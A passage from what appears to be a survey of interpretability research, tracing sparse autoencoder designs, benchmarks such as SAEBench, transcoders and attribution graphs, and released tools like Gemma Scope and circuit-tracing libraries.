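A more basic problem was that about 65 percent of the largest dictionary's 34 million entries were dead, meaning that they didn't activate once in 10 million tokens. That left only about 12 million in use. In the smallest dictionary, 2 percent were dead. A dead entry is hard to revive because it plays no part in the reconstruction and so gets no signal about how to improve.

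### A fixed number of features

OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) came out in June, less than three weeks after Anthropic's paper, and cites that figure of 12 million. It replaces the L1 penalty with an encoder called TopK, which keeps the k largest values and sets the others to zero. The idea came from a 2013 paper by Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey. Because k is fixed in advance, training minimises only the reconstruction error, and nothing pulls the values down. Researchers can also choose L0 directly instead of searching for a penalty that produces it.

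With a dictionary of 32,768 entries, TopK gave a better trade-off than the ordinary SAE or Glen Taggart's ProLU, and about the same trade-off as DeepMind's Gated SAE. Its advantage over the ordinary SAE grew with the size of the dictionary.

To reduce the number of dead entries, Gao and colleagues initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added a loss term that trains dead entries to predict what the live ones failed to reconstruct. Without these measures, up to 90 percent of entries died in some runs. With them, only 7 percent died in their largest SAE, which had 16 million entries and which they trained on GPT-4's activations over 40 billion tokens.

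The GPT-4 SAE looks much better on one measure than on another. DeepMind had reported how much of the language model's performance survives with the reconstruction in place, on a scale where 0 percent is the performance with the activation replaced by zeros. The GPT-4 SAE scores 98.2 percent on this scale, but zeroing the residual stream does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction scores well. Gao and colleagues preferred to measure how much compute it would take to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-4 does with the reconstruction in place. They found that it would take 10 percent of the compute used to train GPT-4.

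### Thresholds

TopK fixed the bias but used the same number of features for every token. DeepMind's next design, described by Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) in *Jumping Ahead*, let that number vary. It replaced the ReLU with a JumpReLU, which sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Training finds a separate threshold for each feature.

Suppose the encoder's raw value is 1 when a feature is present, and anything up to 0.3 when it is absent. A ReLU lets any positive value through, so it can give false readings when the feature is absent. Subtracting 0.3 from every value first would remove the false readings, but it would also lower the true one to 0.7. A JumpReLU with its threshold at 0.3 removes the false readings and leaves the true one at 1.

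The threshold was hard to learn because JumpReLU SAEs directly penalize the number of active features. For any single input, moving the threshold slightly nearly always changes nothing. Over many inputs, however, raising it slightly turns off the few activations just above it, which on average reduces both accuracy and the number of active features. Rajamanoharan and colleagues derived this average effect and estimated it from inputs whose raw values fall in a narrow window around the threshold, which gave them the slope they needed to train it.

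They tested dictionaries of 131,000 entries on three layers of Gemma 2 9B. JumpReLU consistently beat Gated SAEs and was at least as good as TopK, often slightly better. Five human raters found the three kinds of features about equally interpretable. JumpReLU and TopK had more features than Gated SAEs that were active on over a tenth of tokens. These features tended to be hard to interpret, but they made up less than 0.06 percent of the dictionary. They described their contribution as a mild improvement.

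OpenAI had identified TopK's fixed k as a defect and suggested fixing only the average number of features per token. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) did this by keeping the largest values across each training batch, so that k is only an average. Suppose two tokens have raw values (5, 4, 3) and (2, 0.2, 0.1), and k is 2. TopK keeps 5 and 4 from the first token and 2 and 0.2 from the second, so it drops a 3 but keeps a 0.2. BatchTopK keeps 5, 4, 3 and 2. In practice, it used a single feature on some tokens and over 80 on others.

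BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK on both GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. It also reconstructed them better than JumpReLU on both models. Its reconstructions damaged GPT-2 Small's predictions less than JumpReLU's did, but on Gemma 2 2B this was true only at the sparsest setting, with 16 active features. Bussmann and colleagues didn't test whether the features were interpretable, but expected them to be about as interpretable as TopK's because the designs are so similar. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still uses BatchTopK for all its SAEs.

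By the end of the year the designs had largely converged, and the remaining differences were mostly in how they were trained. A Gated SAE with shared weights is mathematically a JumpReLU SAE that learns its thresholds differently. BatchTopK also switches to a threshold after training, so that a token's features don't depend on the other tokens in the batch.

### How far the comparisons agree

Groups had mostly shared ideas in 2023 and tested them in their own ways, but in 2024 they could also rely on each other's comparisons. DeepMind left ProLU out of its July tests because OpenAI had already shown that ProLU did worse than Gated and TopK SAEs. DeepMind used OpenAI's remedy for dead entries to train its TopK SAEs, and a revised penalty from Anthropic to train one version of its Gated SAEs. Anthropic had also compared TopK and Gated SAEs, and DeepMind cited the results.

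Outsiders also found mistakes. Sam Marks spotted an error in a derivation in the Gated paper, and Tom Conerly of Anthropic and Tom McGrath spotted errors in an appendix to the JumpReLU paper. These errors were small, but people only find errors like these when they go through the details, probably in order to use them.

A laboratory that tests its own design against others has an incentive to tune its own more carefully, so agreement between laboratories counts for more than any one result. The laboratories agreed that all the new designs reconstruct activations better than the ordinary SAE at the same L0. They agreed much less on how the new designs ranked. A later comparison on Gemma 2 2B put BatchTopK first, then TopK, JumpReLU and Gated, though the gaps nearly vanished above 100 active features. DeepMind had found JumpReLU level with TopK or ahead of it on a larger model in the same family.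 The groups were also not fully independent, since Neel Nanda co-wrote both DeepMind papers, the BatchTopK paper and the later comparison.

### Problems that better reconstruction didn't solve

The scale doesn't show whether the features mean anything. Gao and colleagues gave the extreme case of a dictionary with a separate entry for every possible activation, which would explain nothing even though it would reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active feature.

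As a dictionary grows, a general feature tends to break up into narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. A feature for bridges might become separate features for suspension bridges, railway bridges and particular famous bridges. The list of features therefore depends partly on how large a dictionary someone chose to train, though the splitting isn't necessarily wrong.

Feature absorption is worse, because it makes a feature unreliable without any sign that something is wrong. Suppose a model represents "mammal" and "pig" as two directions of length one, at right angles, and the word "pig" activates both. A dictionary with one entry for each direction needs two active features to represent "pig", with a total activation of 2. If the "pig" entry instead points along the sum of the two directions, it reconstructs "pig" exactly on its own, with an activation of √2, or about 1.41.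 Both L0 and the L1 penalty fall, while the dictionary stays the same size and the error stays at zero. But the "mammal" entry, which still activates for cows and dogs, no longer activates for pigs.

In 2024, David Chanin and colleagues studied a case in which a feature seems to detect words that begin with a certain letter but misses some for no visible reason. Anyone who used such a feature to watch for something important would also miss some cases. The shared scale can't reveal this flaw and even gives a better score to autoencoders that have it.

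SAE dictionaries trained on the same activations from different random starting points can also contain different features, which Barez and colleagues list among the failure modes of SAEs. Two dictionaries can disagree in this way even when they have the same L0 and the same error. The Conjecture team had taken agreement between dictionaries as a sign of success in 2022, so disagreement casts doubt on the view that the entries are the model's own features.

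### SAEBench

By 2025 there were many new designs, and most papers still judged them mainly by reconstruction at a given sparsity. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, tried to find out whether improvement on that scale brought improvement elsewhere. They trained over 200 SAEs of seven kinds, with 4,000 to 65,000 entries, on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M. They scored them on eight measures:

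- **Loss recovered:** how well the model still predicts text with the reconstruction in place.
- **Automated interpretability:** whether a language model can describe a feature well enough to predict which passages activate it.
- **Sparse probing:** whether one feature, or a few, can identify a labelled concept such as sentiment.
- **Absorption:** how often the feature for a first letter misses words while other features fill in for it.
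- **RAVEL:** whether editing features can make the model place Paris in Japan while it still believes that Parisians speak French.
- **Unlearning:** whether suppressing features removes knowledge of hazardous biology and leaves other knowledge intact.
- **Spurious correlation removal:** whether deleting a few features stops a classifier for professions from relying on gender.
- **Targeted probe perturbation:** whether deleting the features for one category harms only the classifier for that category.

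Gains on the shared scale didn't reliably carry over to other measures. The clearest case was the Matryoshka SAE, which nests smaller dictionaries inside a larger one and requires each to reconstruct the activation by itself. This forces the small dictionaries to learn general features, which reduces absorption. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations slightly worse than TopK and BatchTopK, yet they scored best on five of the eight measures at ordinary levels of sparsity.

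Larger dictionaries showed the same conflict. They improved reconstruction and interpretability scores, but absorption got worse in nearly every design, as did the removal of spurious correlations in most. Matryoshka SAEs largely avoided these declines. The original ReLU design did badly on most measures, including absorption, so the repairs of 2024 had improved more than reconstruction. But the newer designs ranked differently from one measure to the next.

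Karvonen and colleagues noted several limits. Most of the measures need labelled concepts, which cover only a small fraction of a dictionary. The advantage of Matryoshka SAEs in removing spurious correlations didn't appear on the smaller Pythia model. Simpler methods also beat SAEs on several of the tasks, and this comparison became important later.

SAEBench became the standard test, and one of its authors then questioned parts of it. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) repeated the tests with different random seeds, tracked scores during training, and used synthetic data with known features. Two of the tests, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, failed badly. At some settings their scores fell as training went on, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one. Chanin recommends against using either to evaluate SAEs. Matryoshka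 SAEs had come out ahead on both tests, so those results no longer count in their favor. Their lead on RAVEL and absorption is unaffected, although the audit didn't cover absorption.

The audit also helps explain why reconstruction error had been so attractive. In one test, Chanin trained four similar Matryoshka variants from three random starting points each. He could distinguish the variants with any confidence on only seven of 34 scores, four of which measured reconstruction. On several of the other scores, a different variant did best for each starting point.

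Progress on SAEs had come from small changes, each justified by a comparison with the previous design. Chanin argues that these changes add up to real progress only if the measure used to compare SAEs ranks them correctly, and that otherwise people build on changes that merely look better. Reconstruction error is precise enough to detect a mild improvement, but it can favour SAEs with more absorption. Most measures closer to what researchers want from a feature are still too noisy to show which of two similar designs is better.

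## From transcoders to attribution graphs, 2024 to 2025

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) identifies the features that are active when a model reads a text, but it doesn't show how the model gets from one feature to another. While the laboratories were improving their SAEs in 2024, other researchers tried to connect features into circuits, as the *Distill* group had done with the neurons of an image classifier. By March 2025, Anthropic could trace part of a commercial model's computation on a single prompt.

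### The layer in between

Suppose one SAE finds a feature for "kept" before an MLP layer, and another finds a feature after the layer that makes the model predict "mind". To describe the circuit, we would need a number for how strongly the "kept" feature drives the "mind" feature. No single number exists, because the neurons in between apply a nonlinear function. In the earlier example of "kept … in mind", switching on "kept" raises the neuron's output from 0 to 1 when "in" is the current token and otherwise does nothing. Real SAE features typically involve many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity.

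*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the problem with a feature for Polish surnames. An experiment on one text might show that this feature helps to activate a later feature, but it wouldn't show whether Polish surnames always activate the later feature, or whether English surnames would too.

### Sparse feature circuits

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, accepted this limit and measured effects on particular inputs. They closely followed the 2023 recipe of Bricken and colleagues, with the same kind of objective, and trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M. Their change was to treat the SAEs as part of the model. They wrote each activation as

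x = x̂ + ε

where x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction and ε is the error, which made up 1 to 15 percent of the variance. Features and errors both became nodes in the circuit. Since they add up to the original activation, the model's output stays the same.

To find the nodes that matter, take the inputs "The teacher" and "The teachers", and let m measure how strongly the model prefers "are" to "is". The indirect effect of a node a is the change in m when a takes the value it has on the second input while the model reads the first:

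IE = m(first input, with a = a₂) − m(first input)

Running the model separately for every node would take too long, so Marks and colleagues estimated the effect from a slope:

IE ≈ (slope of m with respect to a) × (a₂ − a₁)

If the slope is 0.5 and the feature goes from 1 to 3, the estimate is 1. Two forward passes and one backward pass through the network give this estimate for all nodes at once. Because their model was small, the researchers could use a more accurate version that computes the slope at ten points between the two values.

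On subject–verb agreement, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. This comparison makes the features look somewhat better than they are, because some of the nodes are error nodes, and one error node can carry as much information as a whole activation. Marks and colleagues acknowledged this, and found that removing the residual stream's error nodes severely disrupted the model. The circuit they examined by hand had 86 nodes and accounted for only about a fifth of the performance.

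They also used the method to repair a classifier trained to predict professions from biographies in which gender and profession were perfectly correlated. After a person removed the features that looked irrelevant to profession, accuracy on balanced data rose from 62 to 88.5 percent.

### Transcoders

Dunefsky and colleagues got past the obstacle by replacing the MLP layer. An SAE takes an activation and rebuilds the same activation, but a transcoder takes the layer's input x and predicts its output:

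z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

Training minimises

L = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

Only the target of the first term differs from an SAE's objective. Two earlier works had proposed the idea without exploring it.

Each transcoder feature has an encoder direction, which determines what activates it, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the stream. At the same token, feature i in one layer contributes to feature j in a later layer the amount

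zᵢ × (decoder of i · encoder of j)

The activation zᵢ depends on the text, but the dot product depends only on trained weights, so researchers can study it without running the model. They can also compute which tokens would directly activate a feature. For one feature in GPT-2 Small, the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", mostly endings of Polish surnames.

To check that transcoder features were no harder to understand than SAE features, the researchers rated 50 of each from Pythia-410M without knowing which were which. They judged 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features interpretable. In models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders also matched or beat SAEs on sparsity and on how well the model still predicted text. Published comparisons since then have ranked the two differently, according to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural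 Networks* (2026).

Transcoders made the connections simpler, but a transcoder computes a layer's output in its own way, which may differ from the model's. An SAE, by contrast, describes activations that the model itself produced.

### Crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders

Transcoders trained one layer at a time tend to learn the same feature in layer after layer. One reason is that in many models the residual stream grows in magnitude from layer to layer, so a signal fades relative to the rest unless later layers amplify it. For an analogy whose answer is Copenhagen's country, one path through the per-layer features was seven steps long and contained only Copenhagen features.

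In October 2024, Jack Lindsey and others at Anthropic introduced the crosscoder, which describes several layers (or several models) with a single set of features. If x(l) is the activation at layer l, a crosscoder computes

f = ReLU(Σₗ W_enc(l) x(l) + b)

and rebuilds every layer from f. Its training minimises

L = Σₗ ‖x(l) − x̂(l)‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ Σₗ ‖W_dec,i(l)‖

where W_dec,i(l) is the direction that feature i adds at layer l. The objective is an SAE's, summed over layers, and a feature that persists through ten layers now needs one entry instead of ten. On an 18-layer model, a crosscoder reached a lower loss than separate SAEs with the same total number of features. At large scale, however, it needed about twice the compute to reach the same loss, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports.

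A crosscoder of this kind is awkward for tracing a computation, because its features read from all layers at once and don't belong to any one step. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, combined it with the transcoder. In their cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads the stream at one layer and helps to predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

a(l) = JumpReLU(W_enc(l) x(l))

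ŷ(l) = Σ W_dec(k→l) a(k), summed over all layers k up to l

If y(l) is the true MLP output, training minimises

L = Σₗ ‖ŷ(l) − y(l)‖² + λ Σₗ Σᵢ tanh(c ‖W_dec,i(l)‖ aᵢ(l))

Here W_dec,i(l) is all the decoder directions of feature i in layer l, joined into one vector. The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so making an active feature stronger soon adds almost nothing to the penalty. JumpReLU came from Google DeepMind's SAEs.

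On the Copenhagen analogy, the cross-layer transcoder collapsed the chain of repeated features into features in layer 1. In one comparison of graphs for the same prompt, the average path from input to output was 2.3 steps with cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 with per-layer ones.

Anthropic trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 10 million features on an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training a transcoder with 2 million features for Google's Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip, and that training one with 5 million features for the 9B version would take about 3,844 hours. The software has since improved, and *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports training 65,536 features per layer for Llama 3.2 1B in 17 hours on eight H100s.

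### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph is a diagram that shows which features influenced which others, and by how much, when a model answered one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues build it as follows.

They first replace every MLP layer with the transcoder's features. They keep the attention layers but fix each head's attention pattern to the one it had when the original model read the prompt. They also fix the normalisation factors that rescale the stream before each layer. Attention patterns and normalisation factors both depend nonlinearly on the activations, and with both fixed, everything between one feature and the next is linear.

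The transcoder's predictions are imperfect, so the method then adds an error node at each token and layer, equal to the difference between the true MLP output and the prediction. As in sparse feature circuits, the error nodes make the output match the original model's exactly on the prompt. This would happen however bad the transcoder was, so the match isn't evidence that the graph is accurate. Error nodes influence other nodes, but the graph doesn't show what produces them.

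Next come the edges. The edge from a source s to a target t is

A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

where a_s is the source's activation and w(s→t) is the strength of the connection, added up over all the routes through the stream and the frozen attention heads. Suppose a "Texas" feature has an activation of 2.0 and a connection of strength 0.3 to a "say Austin" feature. It contributes 2.0 × 0.3 = 0.6. If three other nodes contribute 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1, the total is 1.0. With a threshold of 0.5, "say Austin" is active at 1.0. Without "Texas" the total would be 0.4 and the feature would stay off.

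Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. They take the absolute values of a node's incoming edges and scale them to add up to 1. In the example the absolute values total 1.4, so "Texas" gets a share of 0.6 / 1.4, or 0.43. If "say Austin" has an influence of 0.5 on the output, "Texas" has an influence of 0.43 × 0.5, or about 0.21, along this path. If A is now the table of all these shares, the influence over paths of every length is

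B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. Dropping the least influential nodes typically leaves a tenth of them and costs about 20 percent of the explained behaviour.

Hundreds of nodes often remain, and a person sorts them into groups. One prompt required the acronym of a made-up organization, the National Digital Analytics Group. Three features responded to the word "Digital" in different contexts, but only the word's first letter mattered for the answer, so the researchers merged them. They tried to automate the grouping but found no method good enough.

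The graph describes the replacement model, so it provides only hypotheses about the original model. To test a hypothesis, the researchers change a group of features in the original model, usually by setting their activations to a negative multiple of the normal value, and check whether later features and the output change as expected from the graph.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could reach this answer by first identifying the state as Texas, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

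The graph contained both. "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which promoted "say Austin". Features for the word "capital" activated a group that promotes the names of capitals in general, and this group also fed into "say Austin". The graph also had direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin".

The team had fixed its labels and groups before it ran the interventions. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" largely unchanged. Inhibiting "say a capital" led the model to give answers that weren't capitals.

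In the most convincing test, the team ran a similar prompt about Oakland and noted which features stood for California. They then went back to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin couldn't produce that answer. Some replacements that weren't US states also worked, but their features had to be switched on more strongly. A joint review from five organisations, by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, describes the same intermediate step, along with shortcuts, in the much smaller Gemma 2 2B.

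In another case, Claude 3.5 Haiku continued the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. Changing these features affected the final word only when the researchers changed them at the line break. They found such features in about half the poems they tried. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses the same graph-building algorithm to study planning.

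### How often it works

Lindsey and colleagues estimated that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even their graphs cover only a small part of what the model does.

Ameisen and colleagues measured how often the research model's replacement, run without error nodes, picked the same next token as the original model. With the largest cross-layer transcoder, it did so 50 percent of the time. The test excluded tokens that the original model got wrong and easy tokens, on which it was at least 80 percent confident. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports a much higher figure, 98.7 percent, for a model with 0.6 billion parameters on prompts from its own study.

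The reconstruction was worse for Claude 3.5 Haiku than for the research model, with a normalised error of 21.7 percent against 11.5 percent, even though it used more than twice as many active features per token. The researchers couldn't trace why the model refused one request for malware, the sort of prompt a safety team would want to understand. The request was disguised by odd capitals and misspellings, and nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes.

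### Goodfire's test on a known mechanism

Nobody knows in advance how Claude 3.5 Haiku works, so its graphs can't be checked against a known answer. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* used a task whose mechanism was already partly known. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 Small should continue with a number above 11. In 2023, Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien had found MLP neurons that suppress years before the starting year and promote later ones.

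Goodfire's transcoder matched the model's next token 59 percent of the time, in line with Anthropic's results. The graph for the 1711 prompt revealed several features that did something like "greater than", without the laborious experiments of the original study. But these features generalised less well than the neurons. One promoted years above 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it promoted 62 even when the starting year was 90. Another was active only for starting years from 6 to 14. The graph also included a feature that promoted even numbers after odd ones and was active in phrases such as "pros and cons", and an influential one that promoted small numbers, which is wrong for this task.

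Goodfire concluded that the method found relevant features but gave a less clean picture than the 2023 study. The method may be only part of the reason, because Goodfire chose its features from one prompt, whereas Hanna and his co-authors had combined many. With a prompt about 1711, one would expect to find a feature for starting years near 11. Goodfire also used a measure of each feature's effect that was designed for ordinary transformers. Still, the result shows that a replacement can break one general mechanism into many special cases.

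### Does the replacement work like the original?

The main objection to attribution graphs is that the replacement model may reach the original model's answer in a different way, in which case the graph accurately describes the wrong computation. Ameisen and colleagues raise this objection themselves and concede that even a transcoder with no error on its training data might have learned a different function.

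Cross-layer features increase the risk. In the Copenhagen example, the per-layer graph contained Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforced each other from layer to layer. If the original model does this too, the shorter cross-layer graph omits this reinforcement.

Addition is a harder case. On 36 + 59, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has one path for the approximate size of the sum and another for its last digit. The last-digit path includes a lookup feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. When the researchers suppressed the feature for the final 6, the model answered 98, as if it had kept the tens digit and added 9 to 9. Suppressing the feature for the final 9 gave 91, which doesn't fit that explanation. But Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark found that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them with something like trigonometry. Lindsey, Ameisen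 and colleagues warn that transcoders can "shatter" such geometric structures, so the lookup features may be fragments of a helix. Ameisen and colleagues regard the lookup and helix accounts as complementary.

They answer the general objection in three ways. They train on varied text, which leaves less room for a function that only works on familiar inputs. They require the replacement to match every layer's MLP output, which rules out many alternative routes to the same answer. They also test the graphs on the original model. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model.

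The tests are only partly independent of the graph, because the intervention uses the same weights. With attention frozen, a direct effect of one feature on the next is nearly certain to appear, and only the later effects could fail to match the graph. The Sacramento answer is therefore better evidence than the weakening of "Texas" after "Dallas" was suppressed. Lindsey and colleagues likewise treat effects on the model's output as the most important. The tests are also less independent because the team usually chose the layer range where the intervention had the largest effect.

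Ameisen and colleagues also perturbed the replacement model and the original model in the same way and compared the results. The changes pointed in similar directions one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions), but the differences grew considerably from layer to layer. So the evidence supports short, coarse claims, such as that a Texas step exists and matters, much better than claims about long chains of individual features.

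*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) questions the commonly reported replacement score, which is the share of influence that runs from the input to the output through features rather than starting at an error node. The paper classes this score as a measure of reconstruction, and argues that a replacement model should predict the original's outputs on its own and respond to disturbances in the same way. In the joint review, extra training brought the replacement's predictions closer to the original's but didn't improve the replacement score.

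### Attention, neurons and other kinds of model

Attribution graphs leave out a large part of the computation because they treat attention patterns as fixed. When an induction head completes a second "Aunt" with "Sally", the graph shows only that "Sally" came earlier in the text, not why the head attended to it. Elhage and colleagues could explain that in 2021, and Ameisen and colleagues admit that their method is something of a step backward here. For multiple-choice questions, the graph similarly leaves out how the model recognised the correct option.

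*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) addresses this by training a model further so that its heads attend to fewer tokens. In a version of GPT-2 trained this way, 90 percent of the attention-mediated influence between features ran through 16.1 times fewer token pairs than in the ordinary model. The drawback is that researchers then explain the modified model rather than the original.

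Researchers in 2026 also examined whether transcoders are necessary. In Anthropic's tests, neurons did clearly worse than either kind of transcoder, but *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that circuits can be described with relatively few neurons, and *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* describes many transcoder features as "neurons in disguise". If neurons work well enough, researchers can skip the expensive training of transcoders and avoid part of the faithfulness problem, since neurons belong to the original model. *ADAG* (2026) builds its graphs from neurons and automates the grouping and labelling that Anthropic's team did by hand.

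The advantage of cross-layer transcoders over per-layer ones has also only partly held up. It appeared again on GPT-2 in the joint review, but *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found the two very similar in an image model. Both did well when they replaced the last few layers and worse when they replaced every layer.

Researchers have also extended the method to images. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to a version of Gemma 3 that accepts images. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 of the MLPs it studied in FLUX.1, an image generator, and got qualitatively the same pictures from the same prompts. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) instead trains a classifier to predict from an attribution graph's structure whether a step in a model's reasoning is correct.

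### The four signs of accumulation

Anthropic's attribution graphs clearly depend on earlier work, and Anthropic would have had to develop much of the method from scratch without it. Ameisen and colleagues describe the core logic of their graphs as essentially that of Dunefsky and colleagues, extended to cross-layer features. The frozen attention comes from the 2021 transformer framework, and sparse feature circuits already included error nodes.

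Researchers also clearly used methods from outside their own groups. Academic researchers adopted SAEs, which Anthropic had helped to develop, Anthropic adopted the academics' transcoder method, and Goodfire and others then adopted Anthropic's attribution graphs.

Researchers shared code and trained models less consistently. Marks and colleagues released their code, data and autoencoders, and Dunefsky and colleagues released their code. Anthropic published pseudocode for pruning, advice on training and the code for its graph viewer, but kept Claude's weights private. Goodfire used the viewer and wrote its own code for building the graphs. Soon afterwards, an open-source library, Circuit Tracer, let others build graphs without writing their own code.

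Correction is the weakest of the four. Cross-layer features fixed the duplication in per-layer transcoders, and later tests narrowed the claims made for them. These improvements are real but concern how well the tool works. The most specific challenges to whether a graph describes the model's own mechanism come from greater-than and addition, two tasks where researchers had an account from another method to compare with the graph.

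## Shared code, released dictionaries and training for newcomers

When Conjecture's researchers tried sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on a language model in 2022, they trained the model themselves, wrote their own code and kept it private. By 2025, anyone could open a website, type a sentence and get an attribution graph for Google's Gemma 2 2B. In between, several groups released software, teaching material and pre-trained dictionaries, which saved others from starting from scratch.

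### Software for looking inside models

Researchers who study the inside of a language model have to record its activations as it runs, and often change one partway through and let the model continue. TransformerLens, which Neel Nanda and Joseph Bloom released in 2022, lets them do both with the most common open-weight models. It gives these models the same structure and the same names for their parts, so an experiment on GPT-2 needs few changes to run on Gemma. But someone has to add each new kind of model to the library.

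nnsight, by Jaden Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, works with a much wider range of models from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. The associated National Deep Inference Facility runs models on its own servers for researchers who lack the hardware.

SAELens (2024), by Bloom, Curt Tigges, Anthony Duong and David Chanin, trains SAEs and loads ones that other people have trained. Google's download page for *Gemma Scope 2* gives instructions for loading the dictionaries with SAELens.

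A dictionary is only a large table of numbers. To find out what an entry responds to, someone has to run the dictionary over a lot of text and collect the passages that activate the entry most. Neuronpedia, a website that Johnny Lin started in 2023, displays these passages for published dictionaries, along with descriptions written by a language model.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) ran GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B in TransformerLens, used two ready-made SAEs for Gemma from Google DeepMind, and released its own GPT-2 dictionaries on Neuronpedia. The paper contradicts the hope that an SAE would find a model's one correct list of features, so the shared tools also made it easier to criticise the method.

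### Dictionaries that anyone can download

Copying code costs almost nothing, but training a full set of dictionaries is expensive. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) thought this cost was holding back research outside industry. In *Gemma Scope*, they released SAEs for every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and for some layers of 27B.

Much of the difficulty in training an SAE comes from the activations it trains on. DeepMind wanted to train many SAEs on the same activations, so it saved them to disk. The activations for eight billion tokens, taken from one place in one layer of the 9B model, took up about 100 tebibytes. Storing them for 10 to 100 days was still typically at least ten times cheaper than running the language model again to regenerate them. Lindsey and colleagues, in the joint review by five organisations, estimate that the activations for a billion tokens from all layers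 of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters would need over 130 terabytes. They advise most researchers to keep a small buffer of activations and refill it during training.

*Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) released a similar set for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B two months after Gemma Scope. The team, mostly at Fudan University in Shanghai, wanted to spare others from training the same SAEs. It also released its software for training and viewing them.

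| Release | Date | Models | Dictionaries | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | August 2024 | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, parts of 27B | Over 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 counting versions with different sparsity | Over 30 million features; over 20 percent of GPT-3's training compute; about 20 pebibytes of activations |
| Llama Scope | October 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | 256 SAEs | 32,000 or 128,000 features each |
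| Gemma Scope 2 | December 2025 | Gemma 3 in five sizes, base and chat versions | SAEs and transcoders for every layer, plus some that span several layers | Over 1 trillion trained parameters; about 110 petabytes of data |

Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) reports using roughly five times as much storage as the first release. It also drew on what other groups had found since then. It added crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders, which Anthropic had introduced, and trained its SAEs with the Matryoshka method, which reduces feature absorption. For some settings it includes several dictionaries trained from different random starting points, so that users can check whether a feature appears in all of them.

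To do this, they needed code from a rival, OpenAI. A cross-layer feature writes to its own layer and every later one, so a model with 26 layers needs 26 + 25 + … + 1 = 351 blocks of decoder weights, compared with 26 for ordinary transcoders. But nearly all features are inactive on any given token, and OpenAI had published code in 2024 that skips the inactive ones. With a variant of that code, the computation grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers instead of its square. The weights still take up a lot of memory, and the team released cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models.

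Google DeepMind acknowledged in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it had by this time lowered the priority of basic research on SAEs, but it still expected the dictionaries to be useful to others.

### From Anthropic's method to an outside paper

In late May, two months after the papers on attribution graphs, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library for building such graphs. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote the library in the Anthropic Fellows Program, mentored by Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey. Hanna had also co-written the 2023 study of "greater than" that Goodfire used as a test case.

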